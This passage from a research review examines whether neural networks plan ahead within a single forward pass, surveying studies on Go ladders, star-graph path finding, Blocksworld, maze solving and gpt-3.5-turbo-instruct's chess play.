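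This speed is a reason to doubt that the network plays the ladder out internally. Information can travel only two points per block, and in Du's example the breaker is far enough away that it needs at least four blocks to affect the ladder move. The ladder would take roughly 30 plies to reach the breaker, since each diagonal step takes four. Four blocks contain only eight convolutions, too few to work through the ladder one ply at a time. The network may instead have learned a heuristic, checking the diagonal for a defending stone, that gives the same answer as a long calculation.

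Du's experiment does not establish which method the network uses. The components Du identified as feeding channel 118 account for only 31.5% of the full difference between the boards, and the detailed analysis covers ladders in only one of four directions. The network has separate mechanisms for the others, as we might expect if it had learned patterns instead of a general procedure.

A shortcut of this kind should fail on complicated ladders, and there is some evidence that Go networks do. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a test with 1,655,000 ladders from played games. The defender escapes in half of them, and the researchers trained probes on Go networks to predict which. They report that their results agree with an earlier finding by the developers of the program ELF OpenGo that such networks struggle to recognise ladders fully.

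Go networks also misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring. An expert who commented on Du's study suggests that the networks pass counts from stone to stone, and that around a ring they add the same count more than once. They might be counting liberties, or eyes (enclosed points, two of which make a group safe). Nobody had tested this explanation inside a network at the time, but programs can exploit the weakness. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, an adversary that exploits a flaw common to several Go programs won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo without training against it. ELF OpenGo ran 80,000 simulations per move, more than enough to beat top human players. Search did not fully correct the error, probably because it uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches.

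## Finding a path through a graph in a single forward pass

Du's experiment did not settle whether the Go network calculated a ladder or recognised it. Graph puzzles avoid much of this ambiguity. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and researchers who generate their own graphs can choose how many steps a solution takes and leave out the cues that a heuristic would need.

### A star graph with three branches

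Suppose node Q is the centre of a star with three branches. One branch runs from Q through M and B to T, another through R and D to W, and another through H and P to J. The model receives the nine edges in random order:

B–T, Q–H, D–W, M–B, Q–R, H–P, R–D, P–J, Q–M

The model also receives the starting node, Q, and the target, W, and has to name the first node after Q on the path to W. The edges that contain Q narrow the answer to H, R or M. Nothing else near Q helps, because the branches are alike and the labels are random. A model that guesses among H, R and M will be right one time in three, or 1/*k* of the time with *k* branches.

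Working back from the target solves the puzzle. The only edge that contains W is D–W, so D comes before W. The other edge that contains D is R–D, so R comes before D. R is next to Q, so the answer is R. Xu and colleagues count this as three latent steps, one for each edge between the target and the start. A model trained only on branches of this length could stop after two look-ups, because it would not need to check that R is next to Q. Their figures may therefore be one higher than the number of look-ups a model needs.

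Tracing one path backwards is look-ahead without search, because the model never compares the branches. A model could also work forwards from Q, but it would have to follow all the branches at once or in turn. With only two branches, it could follow one and pick the other if the first did not end at the target. Star graphs are therefore a better test of how many dependent steps a network can take than of whether it compares alternatives.

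### One edge per layer, or merging known stretches

A transformer can find a path through a tree by working backwards from the goal, climbing one edge in each layer. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found this method in a six-layer network with 1.2 million parameters, which they describe in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*. They had trained the network to write the path from the root of a binary tree, where each node has at most two children, to a chosen leaf. After training on 150,000 random trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones, choosing each node in a single forward pass.

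The first layer copies the name of each edge's upper node to the position of its lower node, so one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. In each later layer, an attention head extends a chain that starts at the goal. It finds the edge whose lower node matches the latest node in the chain and adds that edge's upper node. A model with *L* layers can climb *L* − 1 edges this way, which is five in this network.

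If the head in layer ℓ supplies only the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that share that node. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped these outputs between such trees, and the model performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five edges. This is strong evidence for their account, because the swap would have disrupted any other tree-specific information that the head supplied.

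For longer paths, the model also traces stretches from other nodes in parallel. It stores these stretches at positions whose own content isn't needed, such as commas, where a probe could read them with an F1 score of 0.93. If the last position holds the stretch from B to the goal and a comma holds the stretch from A to B, the model can join them and move up several edges at once. Replacing the stored stretches with those from other trees had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

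The model also had a fallback heuristic: it favoured child nodes that have children of their own, because a leaf that is not the goal is a dead end. This would not help in a star graph, where the first node on every arm has a child.

A network can extend its reach much faster by merging stretches of a path than by following the path one edge at a time. Suppose every node in a chain numbered 1 to 9 starts with a record of the next node. In the first layer, node 1 copies node 2's record and so reaches node 3. All the other nodes do the same at once, so node 3's record now extends to node 5. Node 1 can copy that record in the second layer to reach node 5, then copy node 5's record in the third to reach node 9. Three layers of merging cover eight edges, and each further layer can double the reach.

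*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) found evidence of this method in transformers that also had six layers. The networks solved problems up to 20 steps deep almost perfectly, which would be impossible if they followed only one edge per layer. To identify the method, the researchers changed individual attention weights, recorded which ones affected the answer, and worked out what information those connections carried. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken series of merges covered the whole path. This was true of almost all inputs in the trained networks, but not in an untrained one. Many merges joined shorter stretches than they could have, so the distance covered did not always double.

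The theoretical limit is higher still. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can work out which nodes are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to 3^*L*. The diameter is the longest distance between any two connected nodes, so six layers could handle 729 steps. The number of layers therefore only loosely limits what a network could do in one pass, but getting a network to learn such a method in training is much harder.

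### Does next-token training prevent look-ahead?

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that the standard way of training language models can stop them from learning to look ahead. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of the correct answer with all the earlier correct tokens in its input. In the star above, the answer is the path Q, R, D, W. When the model predicts D, its input already contains R, so it can find D by following the edge R–D, without using the target.

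Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first node after Q requires look-ahead, so once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting that node is the only part of the task that still trains it to work backwards.

They argue that this signal is too weak because it is all or nothing. Suppose the solution takes *l* operations in a row and the model has |*C*| candidates for each. One wrong operation produces a wrong first node, so getting most of them right earns no more than getting none right. A learner that has to try the combinations would need on the order of

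|*C*|^*l*

attempts. With ten candidates and five operations, that is 100,000. The argument explains why learning gets harder so quickly with depth, but it doesn't prove that learning is impossible, since a real network may not have to try the combinations one by one.

The researchers trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent network called Mamba on up to 200,000 star graphs. All three fitted the training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a branch at random, as the researchers had predicted. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, even if it led away from the target. Models that learned to write the path backwards from the target did much better.

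Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct answer in the input with meaningless tokens, so that the model had to predict every node from the graph alone. This was usually too hard for the models to learn. On some easier graphs, they learned to predict the later nodes before the earlier ones, as if working back from the target. Since removing the shortcut let some models learn the first node, the shortcut probably caused at least part of the original failure.

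Research on other training objectives supports this. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to predict several upcoming tokens at once are consistently better at finding paths. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, this objective leads the model to attend to the target first and then trace the path backwards. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that training a model to predict hidden states gave close to 100% accuracy on all the star graphs tested.

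Predicting more tokens does not always help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on graphs with five branches of length five. Only a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens solved them perfectly.

Yet Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to look ahead with ordinary next-token training. Their choice of graphs probably explains the difference. A path through a binary tree can fork at several nodes, so knowing the previous node often leaves two options open. Each step down the path also brings the model closer to the goal, so each training example can include decisions one, two and three edges away from it, and the model can learn the easy ones first.

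Saparov and colleagues built such a range of difficulty into their training data. They defined a problem's lookahead as the number of steps the model must search to tell the right first move from the wrong ones. Simple random graphs usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly even at five. They therefore generated problems with lookaheads from 1 to 20 in equal proportion, and a network trained on these solved nearly all of them. The network only had to name the next node, so it could not use the Clever Hans shortcut either.

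Researchers continued to disagree about star graphs. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) called it an open question whether standard language models can learn the star-graph task through teacher forcing. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (October 2025) still described the task as a textbook example of failure in next-token learning.

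### Training on one depth at a time

Xu and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the possible causes. They trained each model to give only the first node, which removes the shortcut, and used graphs with a single depth and number of branches, which removes the easier cases. They then increased the depth one step at a time until the model did no better than guessing.

A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million parameters learned to solve chains of three steps but not four. Training failed at four steps even without the shortcut, so the shortcut cannot be the whole explanation. The success at three steps shows that the all-or-nothing signal can be enough when the chain is short. This is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's measurements of first-node accuracy, which came from branches of at least four steps.

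Eight layers would be enough to climb seven edges at one edge per layer, so a lack of layers does not explain the failure at four edges. Increasing the network to 32 layers, adding attention heads or widening it did not help.

The table shows the greatest depth each trained model reached and the branch counts at which it beat chance at that depth. Xu and colleagues tested 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches.

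| Model | Greatest depth | Branch counts above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-million-parameter transformer | 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | All five |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 | All five |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The larger models did much better on graphs with ten branches than the small transformer, which could not learn to output a neighbour of the starting node. They handled at most two more steps of depth than the small transformer did.

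The models usually learned first to name any neighbour of the starting node, which brought their accuracy up to chance. They then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance while memorising the training graphs. Results near the limit are therefore erratic. At five steps, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but at chance with two or three. Two branches should not be harder than four, so luck probably affects whether a training run succeeds, and repeated runs might raise some of the limits.

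### What it means to reach seven steps

To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, Xu and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A model counts as reaching a depth if it does detectably better than chance for at least one branch count. A model that guessed would pass this test at most once in 100,000 attempts, but a model can pass without being reliable. On 100 graphs with ten branches, 26 correct answers are enough.

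This distinction is especially important for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, which was reliable up to about four steps but showed detectable ability up to seven. The team could not fine-tune the model, so they put three solved examples in the prompt and switched off its reasoning. It was almost perfect at four steps, but its average skill fell to 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. With six steps and ten branches, it chose the right node about 42% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. At seven steps it still beat chance for at least one branch count, but at eight it did not beat chance for any.

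The test can also miss a weak ability that appears at every branch count. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 passed only up to five steps. At six steps, it scored above chance for every branch count, but never by enough to pass with 100 graphs per branch count. In total, it got about 208 of 500 graphs right, while guessing would get about 138. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, so the model had some ability at six steps even without examples.

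Xu and colleagues emphasise how little depth improved with scale. That is true of the fine-tuned models, but the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 depends on the test. With examples in the prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached four steps and GPT-5.4 reached seven. At four steps with ten branches, skill rose from 0.07 for GPT-4o to 1.00 for GPT-5.4. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and they may differ in training as much as in size, but models released since may manage more than seven steps.

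GPT-5.4 used more than one forward pass to answer, because the prompt asked it to put the node between two tags and it had to write the opening tag first. That tag is the same for every graph, so it can't carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next. At most, it gives the model a few extra positions at which to compute.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

When a model fails at six steps, the network may be unable to carry out that many steps in one pass, or training may not have found weights that do it. Xu and colleagues call the second problem discovery, and distinguish it from execution, which is how many steps a model can carry out using a strategy it has already learned.

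The paper measures execution by testing each model, once trained on the hardest task it could learn, on deeper graphs without further training. Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-step problems, stayed above chance on problems of up to eight steps. Yet models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. A network with suitable weights can therefore solve some eight-step problems, even though training on eight-step problems does not produce those weights. The paper's headline figure is eight steps, but it also describes GPT-4o as working four steps beyond its training depth, which would imply nine.

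Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer to write out the whole path from the target back to the first node, then removed the written steps one at a time until it had to give the answer alone. With two branches, it became almost perfect at every depth up to six steps, twice the depth it had reached when trained on answers alone. With three or more branches, it still got no further than three steps. So the same eight layers can carry out a longer computation than they learn from answers alone, but only on the simplest graphs.

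Written steps remove the discovery problem because training corrects each one separately. This is why the large models learned to solve twenty steps in writing after so few updates. But writing works unusually well on star graphs, because only one path leads back from the target. When Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers to write out their search of more complicated graphs, including the dead ends, the models still struggled as the graphs grew.

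On graphs deeper than those in training, many of the models' wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch, including 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models find the right branch but cannot complete all the steps.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B, which trained only on three-step branches, learned to go back exactly two nodes from the target. On a four-step branch, this would always give the second node instead of the first, even if the network had enough layers to reach the first. Testing whether the errors fall at a fixed distance from the target would help distinguish the two explanations. The models that succeeded on deeper graphs must have learned more than a fixed number of look-ups.

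Saparov and colleagues found a similar limit in a network trained on problems with a lookahead of up to 12. It could also solve problems with a lookahead of 13 or 14, but none deeper. They attribute the limit to the incomplete merges, since training never required the network to merge the longest stretches available.

### How firm is the discovery ceiling?

GPT-4o was fine-tuned on only 100 graphs for each task, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer. A hundred one-word answers are unlikely to have taught it to trace edges backwards, so fine-tuning probably strengthened a procedure that it had partly learned in pretraining. The larger Qwen models were trained on 2,000 graphs and the smaller ones on 10,000, which makes the effect of model size harder to judge. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might increase the depth GPT-4o can reach, but they doubt it because performance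 collapses so abruptly from one depth to the next.

They attribute the contrast with Saparov and colleagues' 20 steps to the easy problems in that training set. This is plausible because a network that can already trace five edges needs only one more round of the same computation to trace six. But Saparov and colleagues' network also saw 883 million examples, and each of its tokens could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Either difference might have helped.

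*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (October 2026) tests the role of easy problems more directly. It describes training language models to choose the next step of a proof while the required lookahead gradually increases. Models trained this way learned to look further ahead than models trained without the gradual increase. Progress stalled when the lookahead increased too quickly, as we would expect if each depth builds on the one before.

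The training problems for Qwen3-1.7B went up to a lookahead of 48, though this does not by itself show that the model solved problems of that depth reliably. The gains also carried over to reasoning problems in ordinary language, so what the model learned was not limited to one kind of puzzle. There was still a limit, which the researchers' fits suggest is higher for larger models and for pretrained models.

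Other results show that a wide range of training problems is not enough by itself. Ye and colleagues proved that training their simplified transformer on graphs too large for it to solve pushes it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. Standard transformers also learned the exact method when the training graphs were kept within their capacity. Saparov and colleagues found that networks of a fixed size became less likely to learn their task as the graphs grew. In a separate test on graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not consistently learn the task from fewer examples. The researchers trained only small networks, however, and acknowledge that much larger ones or a gradual curriculum might do better.

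Xu and colleagues' five-step limit therefore applies to training in which every problem has the same depth and only the final answer is rewarded. Ordinary pretraining text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, and a developer could also deliberately train a model on easier problems first. Xu and colleagues see the limit as support for monitoring written reasoning, but it is weaker support for models that were also trained on easier versions of the same task.

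## Mazes and block-stacking problems answered without written reasoning

Most planning benchmarks require a language model to write the whole plan, whereas Xu and colleagues asked only for the first step. The benchmark tasks are more complex than star graphs, but a high score on them is weaker evidence that the model plans ahead, because it can work out each action from the ones it has already written.

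### Three blocks and six actions

In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose a red block stands on a blue one, with a green block beside them on the table. The goal is a single stack with blue on top, green in the middle and red at the bottom. The shortest plan has six actions:

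1. Lift red off blue.
2. Put red on the table.
3. Pick up green.
4. Stack green on red.
5. Pick up blue.
6. Stack blue on green.

Stacking green on red first would achieve part of the goal immediately but leave blue stuck under both other blocks, so a rule that achieves any part of the goal as soon as possible fails here. Another simple rule solves every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. Anyone following it can choose each action from the current arrangement and the goal, without considering later actions. The rule often wastes moves, but in this example it gives the shortest plan.

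*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) uses Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking problems, to test language models. The prompt explains the rules in English, shows one solved problem and describes a new one. A program then checks that the rules allow every action in the model's plan and that the plan reaches the goal. The plan can be any length. In one example, GPT-4 had to move a yellow block off an orange one and stack the orange block on a red one. It also moved the red block unnecessarily, so its plan took six actions instead of four, but it still passed.

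### Renaming the blocks

PlanBench includes versions of its problems that replace the names of objects and actions with misleading words or random strings but keep the logic the same. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared models on 600 ordinary problems and 600 renamed ones. The problems have three to five blocks and need two to 16 actions. The table gives some of the scores from prompts that contained no solved example.

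| Model | Reasons before answering | Ordinary names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | No | 59.3% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 54.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | No | 35.5% | 0% |
| o1-mini | Yes | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 97.8% | 52.8% |

A procedure that used only the logic of the problem would do equally well on both versions, so the models that answered directly must have relied heavily on familiar words. Small Blocksworld problems are also easy to memorise, because three blocks can be arranged in only 13 ways, four in 73 and five in 501. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) treats four-block Blocksworld as finding a path through a fixed map of arrangements, which a model could memorise.

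However, the drop may have occurred because the models had learned a general method that they could apply only to problems about blocks, rather than because they had memorised whole plans. Renaming also makes the task harder, because the model must keep track of unfamiliar meanings while working out the plan. Even o1-preview, which could reason at length, solved far fewer renamed problems, and only 37.3% when the new names were random strings. But the difficulty of translation cannot fully explain the drop, because GPT-4 still solved only 10% when Valmeekam and colleagues included a translation into ordinary Blocksworld terms in the prompt.

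### With and without reasoning since 2025

These scores are from 2024, and models that reason before answering have improved greatly since then. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than 1,000 actions. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, solved 20 of the 360 tasks, and none after the names in the tasks were changed. GPT-5 solved 205 with the original names and 152 with the changed ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and 231. The best conventional planning program solved 234.

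Renaming did not always hide the domain. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure. But it never identified the remaining four, and its score on those fell by only seven tasks in total, so familiarity does not explain most of its success. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement. This rule requires no foresight, but it can produce a valid plan hundreds of actions long.

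GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in more than reasoning, so comparing their scores does not isolate its effect. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared more closely matched models. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying model but no training to reason at length. The tasks were Blocksworld and three other puzzles, with 25 samples at each level of difficulty. On easy problems, the models did as well or better without thinking. Thinking helped on problems of medium difficulty, and on the hardest ones both versions scored zero. Turning thinking off does not necessarily stop a model from reasoning in its visible answer, so the comparison may understate how much written reasoning helps.

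A smaller experiment in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen3-4B on Blocksworld tasks, which it could not solve without extra training. The model solved 29.4% of them after training on correct plans alone, and 50.4% after training that also taught it to abandon failed attempts and backtrack in writing. But backtracking helped solve only about 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only the second version could solve, so most of the gain may have come from the additional training examples rather than from written search.

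### Probing for later block moves

In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents a later action while it writes an earlier one. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on Blocksworld plans of up to six actions. The models had to fill in the missing block in each action, given the correct answers for all earlier actions. On problems with six blocks and six actions, Llama-2-7B completed 61% of plans and Vicuna-7B completed 63%.

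Men and colleagues took 400 correctly solved problems and trained probes to predict the answers to later actions. At the first action, a linear probe on Llama-2 predicted the sixth answer with an accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy was lower for answers further ahead, and it rose for the sixth answer as the model approached it. They conclude that the models represent a few decisions in advance.

Guessing among six colours would score about 0.17, but a probe can beat that without detecting a plan. In one of the paper's examples, white stands on grey, grey on red and red on blue, while black and green stand alone. The goal has grey on black, with red still on blue. The plan is to move white to the table and then grey onto black, so the last answer is "black". Comparing the goal with the starting arrangement is enough to find this answer, because grey on black is the only new pair. The probe might detect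 the result of that comparison even if the model had not worked out the actions in between. A probe trained on an untrained network, or on the text of the prompt alone, would have been a useful baseline. The test set had only 80 problems, and 0.51 is the highest of several probe scores.

Men and colleagues also blocked the models' attention to all the earlier moves, then restored it for one move at a time. In one case, restoring attention to the second move raised the probability of the correct sixth answer by 0.24. They take this as causal evidence of look-ahead, but the experiment shows that past moves affect later ones, and even a model with no foresight must use past moves to work out the current arrangement of blocks. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning, the representation of a later move would have to affect the moves before it. Ma and Rui call information that only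 a probe has detected "planning-compatible", and that term fits this case well.

### Ten correct moves with two decisions

Mazes show more clearly why a long correct answer may require little foresight. In this one, S is the start, G is the goal and # is a wall:

```
S . . . # #
# # # . # #
# . . . . .
# # # # # .
# # # . . .
# # # # # G
```

The solution is to move right three times, down twice, right twice and down three times. A walker who never turns back has a choice at only two of these ten moves. Choosing at random at both junctions would produce the whole path a quarter of the time. Always stepping to the open cell nearest the goal would produce it every time.

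After a language model has written the first five moves, the path reaches the first junction, and the model has to choose only the sixth move. The left branch reaches a dead end after two cells, so even a model that checked it would need to look only three moves ahead. The correct ten-move answer is therefore not evidence that the model planned ten moves ahead.

### Transformers that learn only mazes

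Networks trained only on mazes can represent a whole maze internally. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, found that a linear probe could reconstruct all of a maze's connections from the activations at a single token. The networks' learned token embeddings also had a spatial structure.

A follow-up study, *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024), used mazes of up to 7 × 7 cells. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), the earlier study used sparse autoencoders to show that the internal map affects what the network does. The networks could handle more active features at once than they encountered in training.

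Changing a network's internal map of a maze can show that the network uses the map, but not that it plans its path. If adding a passage to the map changes the path, the network might still be choosing its route one junction at a time. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* also describes "adjacency heads", attention heads that follow the connections between neighbouring cells. These could help a network choose a legal next step without computing the rest of the path. To test for planning, researchers would have to change the representation of a later turn while leaving the map alone, and check whether an earlier turn changes.

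### Paths alone and written searches

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A**, measured how much a written search helps. They trained some transformers to write only the shortest path through a maze, and others to write out a search by the algorithm A* before the path. A* repeatedly examines the cell with the lowest value of

*c* + *h*, where *h* = |*x* − *x*_goal| + |*y* − *y*_goal|

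Here *c* is the number of moves from the start, and *h* estimates the number remaining, ignoring the walls. The written search records every cell that the algorithm reaches and examines, including those on routes it later abandons.

Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, tried to get the same benefit without a written search. During training, they hid a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and had the network predict the hidden ones from the rest:

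loss = −average of log P(hidden tokens | visible tokens)

This trains the network to predict cells many steps ahead and to work backwards from later cells. When tested, the network still writes the path from start to finish, one token at a time.

The table compares the two approaches after training on 100,000 mazes with randomly placed walls.

| Training | Parameters | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 | 30 × 30 |
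|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, path only | 15 million | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Next token, path only | 175 million | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Next token, written search and path | 175 million | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |
| Hidden tokens, path only | 8 million | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

On the larger mazes, writing out the search helped much more than adding parameters. Lehnert and colleagues found that networks trained on paths alone did much worse with 100,000 examples or fewer, but with enough data they matched the weakest of the networks that wrote out a search. Some of the gap therefore reflects how hard it is to learn a method from answers alone, the discovery problem that Xu and colleagues describe.

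The scores somewhat underestimate how many mazes the networks solved, because a path counted as correct only if it exactly matched the one found by A*. In a small example maze from Lehnert and colleagues, two different paths reach the goal in three moves, but only one would count as correct. Nolte and colleagues found that some of the paths marked as errors for their network were as short as the A* path.

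Another test used mazes with exactly one route between any two cells, which removes the ambiguity. On 20 × 20 mazes, networks with 8 million parameters got 100% right after training on hidden tokens and 20.6% after ordinary next-token training. The difference in architecture between the two networks does not explain the gap, because ordinary training did even worse with the architecture used for hidden tokens.

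The 100% score is good evidence that a network can learn to choose between long branches without writing out a search. It does not show how far ahead the network looks, because the paths differ in how many junctions they have and how soon the wrong branches end. Nolte and colleagues also did not examine the network's internal method.

The ordinarily trained network seems to have gone wrong early. On 10 × 10 mazes, it got 45.2% of whole paths and 46.0% of individual tokens right, which suggests that its failed paths contained almost no correct tokens. This would fit Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that next-token training teaches a model to continue a path but not to choose the first step. The evidence is only suggestive, because skipping one cell near the start also puts every later token in the wrong place.

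Some errors occur in writing out the route rather than in planning it. On 30 × 30 mazes, the accuracy of Nolte and colleagues' network rose from 40% to 93.8% when they stored information about token positions at higher numerical precision. At the lower precision used earlier, the network had usually found the right route but skipped or repeated cells when writing it out.

### General language models in mazes

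Recent maze benchmarks for general models rarely isolate what a model can do without written reasoning. In *GraphWalk* (2026), models that received the complete maze in the prompt failed to find valid paths, and their answers often passed through walls or jumped between cells that do not touch. The models included GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as well as o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before answering, so a lack of written reasoning cannot be the only cause of the failures.

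*Assessing Consciousness-Related Behaviors in Large Language Models Using the Maze Test* (2025) reports that models with reasoning consistently did better than versions without it. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best score for complete paths, 52.9%, when the prompt included several solved examples. It scored 20.6% without them. The study also measured how much of each path was correct before the first error, which distinguishes immediate failures from late mistakes.

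In *MazeEval* (2025), eight models moved through mazes one step at a time. Only OpenAI's reasoning model o3 navigated perfectly. The others did much worse once the mazes reached around 9 × 9 cells, and they often walked in loops. Most models could solve only smaller mazes when the instructions were in Icelandic instead of English, so changing only the words made the puzzle harder for them, as it did with renamed blocks.

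High scores can be misleading too. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that models given a picture of a maze turned it into a text grid and then listed possible paths step by step, often using thousands of reasoning tokens. They stopped searching when the path was too long to list. Because these models searched in their written reasoning, their accuracy is not evidence of latent planning.

A score can also look different when compared with a simple baseline. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) compared four language models with a program that moved at random. None of the models did better than the program on mazes of 5 × 4 cells or larger. The models had to discover the maze as they went, so the test partly measured exploration. The four also did not include the strongest models of 2026.

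### Testing the first move

Scoring only the first move is a stricter test, but it would be useless in the ten-move maze above, because there is only one way to leave the start. The maze has to offer a choice at once, and the wrong branch must look as promising as the right one:

```
. . . . . . .
. # # # # # .
S # # # # # G
. # # # # # .
. . . # . . .
```

The upper route reaches the goal in ten moves, and a wall blocks the lower one. Going up or down first leaves the walker equally far from the goal, so always stepping towards the goal does not help choose the first move. In a matched control, the wall would be in the middle of the top row instead of the bottom row. The right first move would then be down, although nothing near the start or the goal would have changed. A model that chose correctly in many such pairs could not be relying only on what is next to the start or the goal.

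Even this would not show that the model looks ten moves ahead. The lower route ends after four moves, so a model tracing it would hit the wall on the fifth. How far the model must look ahead depends on how soon it can rule out the wrong branches, which is how Saparov and colleagues define lookahead. Placing the wall next to the goal would make the wrong branch longer, but a model working backwards from the goal would find the wall immediately. As with star graphs, several branches of equal length would make a better test than two.

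*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) comes closer to this design. Its mazes have a single route between any two cells, so every choice at a junction is right or wrong. It controls difficulty through the number of decisions on the solution path, the density of dead ends, and the total length of the wrong branches relative to the solution. These measures describe the choices in a maze much better than maze size or path length. To measure foresight, researchers would also need to record how long each wrong branch remains plausible and have the model choose at a junction in a single forward pass.

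## Language models playing chess and other board games without reasoning

In chess, the opponent replies after each move, so a language model that writes only its moves must choose afresh every turn and cannot rely on a partly written plan. In September 2023, users discovered that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played surprisingly well this way. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the model to Lichess and lost to it.

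The model completes text instead of holding a conversation. Carlini gave it the beginning of a chess game in PGN, the standard notation, with the names of two famous players at the top and the moves underneath. After "1. e4 e5 2." the most likely continuation is White's second move, so the model writes that move. A move such as "Nf6" takes only a few tokens, which leaves no room to write out alternatives.

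### How well it played

Acher (2023), in *Debunking the Chessboard*, measured the model's strength over 439 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The estimate was an Elo rating of 1750, give or take 50. In the Elo system, the difference between two ratings predicts what share of the points a player will score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_opponent − *R*) / 400))

A player rated 1750 should score about 19% against one rated 2000. Acher puts the model in roughly the top 15% of Lichess blitz players. The model played best when it always chose its most likely token, and sampling more randomly lowered its rating by over 200 points.

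Three other OpenAI models did much worse.

| Model | Type | Games with an illegal move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 16% | About 1750 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 32% | 1305 to 1371 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 93% | None |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 99% | None |

The last row includes games against a player that moved at random, while the others cover only games against Stockfish.

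The 16% makes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct look less reliable than it was. In 53 of the 70 games, it wrote "1-0" or "1-" instead of a move, which is how a game record shows that White has won. It was nearly always playing Black when it did this. Acher checked 48 of these endings with Stockfish, and in 44 of them Black was facing a forced mate or was far behind, so the model may have been resigning. However, Acher's prompt already listed the result as 1-0 at the top. That explains why the model wrote this result, but not why it usually did so only once its position was lost. Only eight of the illegal moves were ordinary mistakes about where a piece could go. Counting every kind of error, 0.3% of its 23,066 moves were illegal.

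### Training data, prompt format and chat tuning

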